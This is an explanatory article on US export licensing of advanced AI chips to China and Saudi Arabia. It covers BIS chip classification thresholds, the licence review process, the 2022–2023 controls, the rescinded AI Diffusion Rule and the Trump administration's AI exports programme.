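# US export licences for AI chips to China and Saudi Arabia

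## How the United States licenses exports of AI chips

An export licence is a government's permission for a seller to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The United States requires one before a company can sell its most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run systems such as ChatGPT, to buyers in certain countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides the applications. From 2022 to early 2025 it mostly tightened the rules. Since 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump has approved large sales to both countries, arguing that American dominance in AI depends on the rest of the world using American technology. Critics think the sales give away the United States' advantage in AI.

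### Why the controls fall on chips

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text, code and images through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the finished model needs chips every time someone uses it. A company with more computing power can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. Clever engineering partly makes up for a shortage of chips, but a rival with more chips can usually adopt the same engineering. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says the purpose of the export controls since October 2022 has been to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier models, for both military and civilian use.

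Chips are much easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Software and trained models can be copied at no cost, and people take their know-how with them when they move. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and officials can count them along the way. They also come from few suppliers. Nvidia and, some distance behind it, AMD sell most of the advanced AI chips that buyers outside China can get, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them.

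The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750*, the rules for handling applications, limits the quantity and value of goods that can be exported under a licence. It sets no such limit for software or technology, since there would be little point in counting copies. BIS also wrote a control on the "weights" of the most advanced models, the numbers that training produces. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. BIS never enforced the scheme and formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

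### The law, and how it reaches Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Section 1753 covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. Section 1754 lets the government keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments. Section 1762 frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear objections before it changes a rule, as the bureau noted in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That rule took effect on the day BIS published it in January 2026, and so did the next major rule, in November. Because the Act contains no list of chips or performance thresholds, an administration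 can loosen or tighten the controls a great deal without asking Congress.

Nvidia designs most of these chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made item to US export controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every advanced chip factory outside China uses American design software and production machinery, so in practice the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip, including those designed by foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a version of the rule specifically for advanced computing chips, which applies to shipments to any country. The law firm Morrison Foerster considered it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it withdrew most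 of the Diffusion Rule.

A Chinese company could evade these rules by ordering its own AI chips from TSMC through a front company and describing them as something harmless. To prevent this, BIS requires a foundry (a contract chip manufacturer) or packaging company that wants to ship an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption with a specification from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the company that packages the chip, if it meets BIS's conditions, can attest that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

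### Classifying the chip

Suppose an American company has agreed to sell 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data-centre operator in Riyadh. It first has to find the product on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips have the number 3A090. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS to classify the product, which the bureau should do within 14 days.

The classification depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

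TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed the manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. TPP is therefore normally the speed on the datasheet times the number of bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

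Two details prevent mistakes. Where a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. And the speed must be the one for "dense" calculation. Many chips can skip some of the zeros in suitably prepared data, and manufacturers like to advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which is typically double. From the makers' published dense speeds at 8 bits:

- Nvidia H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
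- Nvidia H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- AMD MI325X: 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919

With Nvidia's sparse figure, the H200 would score more than 31,000, well over the ceiling of 21,000. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider sales to China of chips below that ceiling. The MI325X is less than half a per cent below it.

A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding controls by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. A second, lower class, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall just outside these limits,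 with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9 on a chip of 814 square millimetres. The government therefore needed a separate order in April 2025 to require a licence for it.

The H200 in the Riyadh order is far above the line. The table sets it beside the other chips that matter most for licensing.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
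| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia GB300, one processor | 60,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia GB300, module with two processors | 120,000 | 16.0 | 5.1 |

H100-equivalents measure a mix of chips by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The column here compares dense speeds at 8 bits. Analysts who compare TPP instead get a higher figure for the GB300, about 3.8 per processor, because that chip reaches its best TPP with 4-bit numbers (15,000 × 4). This difference in method alone can make two estimates of the same shipment differ by half.

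Some people use "GB300" to mean a single AI processor, but Nvidia's GB300 "superchip" is a module that joins two of these processors to one ordinary central processor. An approval for 10,000 GB300s may therefore cover 10,000 AI processors or 20,000, and press reports often don't make clear which.

How well a chip runs AI models also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from its memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each new piece of a word, and this often limits its speed. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but fetches data about a fifth faster, so it runs models much better than its TPP would suggest. BIS accounted for this in January 2026 by setting a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

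### Destination, buyer and the two parts of a rule

Next the seller looks at where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group D contains the countries of concern and has five columns. China is in four of them, including D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). Saudi Arabia is in D:4 but not in D:5. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates used to be in Group D but was out of it by August 2026. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) described this change as part of a significant relaxation and wrote that it was unclear what the United States had received in return.

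Advanced AI chips need a licence for any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, except a few countries that also belong to a favoured group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, in which a legally exported chip reaches a buyer, place or use that its licence does not allow. Exports to a company anywhere in the world also need a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, so the seller has to find out who owns the operator in Riyadh. The seller also has to check the operator against the government's lists of restricted parties and make sure that the chips are not for a prohibited military or weapons use.

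The order for Riyadh and an identical order for Shanghai would both need a licence, but officials will treat the applications differently. In *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, paragraph (a) lists which items need a licence for which places, and paragraph (b) sets the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, it can expect a refusal unless it shows an exceptional reason for approval. In case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each application on its facts, with no starting presumption.

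The licence requirement and the review policy can change separately. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for China but changed the review policy for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell the H200 to China, but it now had some chance of getting one. Newspapers reported this as permission to sell. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because of the change, since companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

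More powerful chips for China still face the presumption of denial that applies to countries in group D:5. A Saudi buyer without a Chinese parent company does not face that presumption. This is the main legal difference between the two countries, and it gives the administration much more discretion over Saudi licences.

The published regulations can be out of date. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In June 2026 the official online edition still contained a licence requirement for every country and a quota of computing power for most of them, although neither was in force.

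### Application and review

The seller applies through BIS's electronic system. A typical application, according to the National Law Review, describes the product, the buyer and its owners, and the intended use, and includes supporting contracts and technical documents. For AI chips, the seller must also attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, which can be conditional on the licence, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile published in August 2026. The seller must also state the shipment's combined total processing performance (TPP), which is about 158 million for 10,000 H200s.

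Part 750 gives the government 90 days to decide on an application or pass it to the President. BIS has the first nine days to check the application and either decide it alone or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State can each review any application. AI chips are controlled for "regional stability", a ground on which Defense and State take the lead, while Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

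If the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder of committees:

1. The chair of the Operating Committee decides after hearing every department.
2. A department that dislikes the result has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority.
3. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes by majority.
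4. The head of a department that loses there can appeal to the President.

A single department can therefore delay a sale and escalate the decision to more senior officials, but it cannot veto the sale. The final decision rests with the President, who can approve the sale over the department's objection.

An application can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops for several reasons. BIS may be waiting for the applicant to answer questions or accept conditions, or seeking assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods. Officials may also be carrying out a pre-licence check to confirm that the buyer exists, is reliable and has been described truthfully. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

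The Departments of Defense, Energy and State are supposed to make independent recommendations, but they rely partly on a file that the Commerce Department controls. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the data systems at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do not give these departments easy access to all relevant information about the parties to a sale, according to the trade-law bulletin *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls report says*.

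When BIS intends to deny an application, it tells the applicant why and what changes might make approval possible. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

### What a licence permits, and what happens afterwards

An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. BIS generally limits the number of AI chips to the quantity on the purchase order. The seller may exceed the approved dollar value by up to 10 per cent if prices change, but it may not ship more chips than approved. It cannot transfer the licence to another company without BIS's consent. It must also inform the buyer of any conditions and, in some cases, obtain a written acknowledgement.

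A licence normally lasts four years and does not require anyone to buy or ship anything. The number of approved chips is therefore the most that can be shipped under those licences, and shipments under a licence approved in 2026 may continue until 2030.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. It can stop a shipment at any stage and order goods already at sea to be returned or unloaded at the next port. If the applicant lied or concealed an important fact, the licence is treated as void from the day it was issued.

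Once the chips are in Riyadh, the US government's control over them depends on what it can find out. The exporter has to keep its records for five years. The operator needs permission to transfer the chips to another Saudi company, unless the licence already names that company as a user. BIS can send officers to check that the chips are where they should be, but only with the host government's cooperation. Counting the chips also does not reveal who is using them over a network from another country.

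## Controls on China and limits on other countries, 2022 to January 2025

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. Sullivan (2022) said the United States had used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under a sliding scale, officials can release each generation of chips to China once American companies have something better. Sullivan's aim called for a limit that does not rise as chips improve. The main threshold for AI chips, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, has not changed since October 2022, although the best chips are now many times more powerful.

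Sullivan also thought that export controls could wear down an adversary's abilities over time, in addition to their preventive role. He said the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

### The thresholds of 2022 and the chips built to pass them

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first general controls on AI chips for China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it gave narrower reasons than Sullivan had: weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. But the licence requirement covered every buyer in China, including ordinary internet companies. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later justified the controls by citing "military-civil fusion",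 China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces.

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800, on the scale that BIS now calls TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the data speed threshold because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly have to pass results to each other, and slow links leave the processors idle much of the time.

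Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, met both thresholds for requiring a licence, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which computed just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It also made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, which cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 but kept the H100's full TPP, more than three times the threshold. Both Chinese versions were legal to sell without a licence, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers.

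Good engineers could partly make up for slower links. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an openly available model that impressed Western researchers. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s for about $6 million (podcast by Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*). The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Nvidia had been free to sell H800s to China for most of 2023, and later closing that gap in the controls did not affect the chips already there.

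### The rule of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the test for links between chips, so that performance alone could bring a chip under control, and adding a test of performance density. The A800 and H800, which the earlier rule had not covered, now needed a licence. For certain chips just below the new limits, an exporter had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to stay within the new limits.

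The same package contained the headquarters rule. Until then the controls had depended only on the place of delivery, so a Chinese cloud company could buy H100s through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. The new rule also took into account the location of the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent, and BIS would presume denial of licence applications for Chinese-owned buyers. The rule covered sales, so a Chinese company could still rent the chips from a foreign owner. BIS knew of this problem, since it asked for public comments on cloud services in the same announcement, but remote access stayed largely open until the rule of November 2026. BIS also issued further guidance on foreign subsidiaries in 2026.

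The third change extended the licence requirement to more of Group D, including D:4, which then contained Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. BIS made the change because it had seen reports that countries of concern were using third countries to obtain chips or gain access to them. It announced a presumption of approval for the additional countries, but officials still had to decide on every shipment. Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at the research institute RAND, said in the discussion with Frazier and colleagues that the government could attach conditions to each licence and negotiate them in private, so other buyers did not know what was expected of them.

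### Chipmaking tools and memory

A ban on buying chips gives China a stronger reason to make its own, and the 2022 rule therefore restricted production as well. BIS required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that could make any of the following:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or less
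- NAND flash, which stores data permanently, with at least 128 layers

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories in China got case-by-case review. The nanometre figures for logic chips are names of manufacturing generations more than measurements. The A100 belongs to the 7-nanometre generation, so the rule reached any factory that could make a competitive AI chip. BIS also restricted how American citizens and residents could help such factories. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment by specialists, many of whom worked for American suppliers. The restriction on help from Americans took effect after five days, and the control on tools immediately.

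Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most important chipmaking machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to make the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship it to China since 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration. The Chinese foundry SMIC has to use older machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and expose the same layer several times to make the patterns fine enough. It has made 7-nanometre chips this way, but each additional step takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so a factory gets fewer working chips for its money. The controls have therefore limited how many advanced chips China can make more than whether it can make them.

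The American controls also depend on other governments. If American companies stop selling a tool and a Japanese competitor does not, China loses little. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, though American and allied rules have never matched completely. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines the allies' legal powers to impose such controls and counts four far-reaching updates to the American rules by the Commerce Department in the Biden administration's last months.

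One of these, on 2 December 2024, added more tools, put about 140 organisations on the Entity List of foreign companies that need special licences, and introduced a control on high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of stacked DRAM chips, sits beside the processor in the same package, and gives AI chips their high memory bandwidth. Nearly all of it was made by three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The control gave the United States a second way to limit Chinese AI chips, because Huawei cannot finish an AI processor without the memory, even if SMIC makes plenty of processors. However, the control came late, and Chinese companies had already built up stocks of the memory.

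BIS's rule of January 2026 relaxed licensing for finished chips such as the H200, but not for chipmaking equipment or memory sold separately. Samsung and SK Hynix, which previously had open-ended permission to equip their factories in China, have needed annual approval in 2026. The memory control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Each H200 includes 141 gigabytes of memory, so a Chinese company that gets a licensed H200 also gets memory it could not legally buy separately.

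### Microsoft, G42 and Chinese equipment

Licence requirements for chip exports to the Gulf soon gave the United States bargaining power with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. G42 wanted American chips, but it had invested in Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment, and American officials worried that technology would leak to China through it. G42 sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove the Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and run G42's AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

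This was the first large deal to offer access to American AI chips in exchange for distance from Chinese suppliers. Egan said Raimondo was closely involved in setting the conditions. The Commerce Department later licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates. Because Microsoft, an American company, operated the data centre, Washington could hold a company within its own jurisdiction responsible.

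The conditions were never fully public, so it is hard to judge whether G42 gave up enough. There was also no obvious way to repeat the negotiations. Heim described them as the trigger for a general policy, because the alternative was to decide separately on the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and everyone else who asked.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general policy, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, and set out how many chips different buyers could receive with or without a licence. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

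Analysts divided the countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and ten members of the European Union. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence or a limit on numbers. The third tier, where the presumption of denial continued, contained China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries were in the second tier, including Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Switzerland, Israel, Mexico and Poland. Egan contrasted this with the government's earlier slogan of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few things for a few countries.

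In the middle tier the rule set limits in TPP. These are the main ones, converted into H100s at 15,832 each:

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licences for a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
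| One trusted national company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. Chips delivered before 2025 and small orders did not count towards the cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that chips for trusted buyers, who had separate limits, did not count either. The 50,000 cap therefore applied to only one kind of purchase, not to a country's total computing power.

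The rule recognised two kinds of trusted buyer, which it called "validated end users". A company from the first tier could get universal status, which let it build data centres in almost any country outside the third tier after a single approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) barred such a company from placing more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, or more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Saudi Arabia, nearly three times the kingdom's ordinary cap.

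National status was for companies from other places and was much harder to get. If a Saudi company wanted 200,000 H100s in Riyadh, its government first had to reach an arrangement with Washington. The company then had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips, advanced Chinese networking equipment or the suppliers, including Huawei, that American telecommunications regulators regard as a security threat. It had to report Chinese investors and joint ventures, name its customers, and meet the US government's security standard for its own sensitive cloud data. It also had to be able to prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Even then, the limit rose quarterly, and the company could not have held all 200,000 chips until the third quarter of 2026. Washington had asked G42 for much the same things, but now the terms were public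 and applied to every applicant.

The rule also controlled model weights, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. It covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached at the time, according to Heim. Training at that level would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for users from outside the first tier. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, BIS exempted published weights and the weights of unpublished models weaker than the best published one. Trusted buyers needed permission to train models above the threshold in middle-tier countries, but they could run finished models there and sell access to them. A Saudi hospital could therefore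 use the best American AI even though no Saudi company could get its weights.

Saudi Arabia both gained and lost from these changes. Unlike Switzerland or Israel, it had already needed licences, and it could now place small orders without one and had a published route to large ones. But the earlier presumption of approval had no numerical limit, and Saudi Arabia, which wanted to become a major owner of AI data centres, now faced one. For large projects, the easiest way around the limit was to let an American cloud company own the chips.

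### The arguments over the rule

The Biden administration wanted the rule to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (White House, 2025). The Trump administration later used the same aim to argue for far larger sales. The two differed over whether the United States should ration chips and attach conditions to access. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. Countries that wanted tens of thousands of chips had to come to the United States, which could ask for something in return. The rule was still looser than what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had called a strategy of control, which would keep leading AI within a small group of allies.

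The administration's second reason for the limits was to curb smuggling and China's use of rented computing. Caps limited how many chips could be smuggled into China or serve Chinese customers over a network, and the trusted-buyer programme required owners to report on their chips twice a year. The Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that the administration also wanted to keep the training of leading models in the United States and a few trusted countries. The 50 per cent requirement for American companies is hard to explain without this purpose.

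Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes". Its vice president Ned Finkle argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and that it controlled technology already found in gaming computers. The last point was weak because, outside the arms-embargoed countries, the rule had an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which covered gaming hardware. Nvidia also had a lot to lose, since it earned more abroad than in the United States and got 17 per cent of its revenue from China, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule.

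Microsoft soon became calmer and said it was confident it could comply. Analysts at SemiAnalysis thought the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already met most of the security standards. A smaller cloud company would have had to pay to meet them first. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule as a chance to extend America's lead. It buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so its interests were opposed to Nvidia's.

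The more serious worry was how countries in the middle tier would respond. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicted that they would slowly move away from American control as their governments came to see dependence on Washington as a risk. Because published weights were exempt, these countries would also have had a reason to build on open models, and DeepSeek was already offering good ones. The European Commission objected that the rule split the EU's single market, with Germany in the first tier and Poland in the second. Egan, who was otherwise sympathetic to the rule, thought it did diplomatic damage even where the caps were too high to matter. She also doubted that BIS, which was short of money and staff, could enforce the rule worldwide.

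Critics predicted that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Heim replied that Huawei's best AI chip on sale, the Ascend 910B, was by his estimate at least four years behind Nvidia's. A database kept by the research group Epoch AI listed about 800 AI models and identified the hardware for some 250 of them. Heim found only two that had been trained on Huawei chips. A colleague had looked for Chinese AI chips in data centres around the world and found few. This is good evidence that China had little to export in January 2025. It is weaker evidence of what buyers would have done once they reached a cap, because until then most of them could buy from Nvidia. Heim himself wanted the government to check the balance again every year. No country reached a cap, because the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

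## The turn to selling, January to November 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14179*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American "global AI dominance" for the sake of competitiveness, national security and "human flourishing". The order did not define dominance or mention chips or exports. It gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

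By the autumn, White House officials were measuring dominance by the share of the world that runs on American technology. In 2022, Jake Sullivan had measured America's position by its lead over its rivals. The choice of measure matters most for China, because selling an AI chip to a Chinese company increases America's market share but helps a rival catch up. The Biden administration had also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", but it excluded China from that goal.

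### The end of the Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule.

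BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explained that, until then, companies had only a statement of what the government intended. Saudi Arabia avoided the caps that were about to apply to it, but its buyers still needed licences, and the number of chips they could get now depended on negotiation.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three pieces of guidance that BIS issued on the same day. In two of them, BIS told exporters how to spot diversion and warned them about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. The third covered Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, and relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods they know were made or shipped in breach of US export rules. A data-centre company in Malaysia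 that bought Ascend chips could therefore face US penalties. The administration was making American chips easier to buy and Chinese ones riskier, both of which favoured American market share.

### The AI Action Plan and the exports programme

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its third part covers foreign policy. People on both sides of the chip debate have since quoted two passages from the full text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

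The passage on exports calls on the United States to meet world demand by selling other countries the whole American AI "stack", from chips and models to finished applications and technical standards, provided they are "willing to join America's AI alliance". Failing to supply them "would be an unforced error", because they would turn to America's rivals.

The passage on enforcement begins by calling advanced computing power essential to both the economy and new military capabilities. It continues: "Denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is therefore "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan recommended several ways to do this:

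- using location-checking features on chips to confirm that they are not in countries of concern
- watching more closely for diversion, especially in countries where BIS has no officer
- controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves
- pressing allies to match American controls, with the foreign direct product rule and tariffs as threats

The passages are compatible as long as they apply to different countries. The plan puts its export policy under the heading "Export American AI to Allies and Partners", and Washington counted China as neither. But a week before the plan, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. It was applying an argument about allies to a country covered by the passage on denial. In January 2026 Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, used this conflict at a congressional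 hearing. He read out the passage on denial as his main message to the committee, then said he had copied it word for word from the administration.

On the day of the plan, Trump also signed the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which created the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department had 90 days to set it up and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group had to offer a complete package for a particular country or region:

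- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, with a description of how much was made in the United States
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for specific uses, such as healthcare or farming

Each proposal also had to explain who would build, own and run the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. A selected group that wants to put Nvidia chips in Riyadh still has to comply with the export rules, including any licence requirement.

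The programme gave the government something to offer besides permission to buy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) saw the new approach as a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it, and thought it would need sustained diplomacy to repair America's reputation. The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, called the programme's funds modest and doubted that the government had enough diplomats and technical experts to make deals everywhere. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* identified a gap in the product, since American companies depend on Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung for advanced wireless equipment. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* strongly supported the programme but wanted changes to its funding and stronger security guarantees.

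### Measuring market share

In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, defined dominance as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share", he said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring American technology's share of the world's AI work by counting tokens, the pieces of words that AI models process. Axios thought this would be very hard, especially for Chinese systems, and there is no agreed method.

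The measure could also give conflicting results, even with better data. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips and gives it away, and businesses in Brazil run it on Nvidia chips too. America's share of chips goes up and its share of models goes down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this objection at the same event, arguing that selling even older chips to China defeats the purpose because they help improve Chinese models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and so slow its progress.

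The two men were defending different businesses. Anthropic sells models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was content for the models to be Chinese. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he told investors that America wins when models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen run best on American hardware.

### The case for selling

Three people made most of the public case for selling chips to China in 2025: Huang; Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issues the licences; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser. Their argument has three premises.

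1. Buyers who cannot get American chips turn to Chinese ones, chiefly Huawei's, and Huawei uses the revenue and experience to improve.
2. Developers stay with the software they know, so the company that supplies their chips now will probably supply them later.
3. Foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

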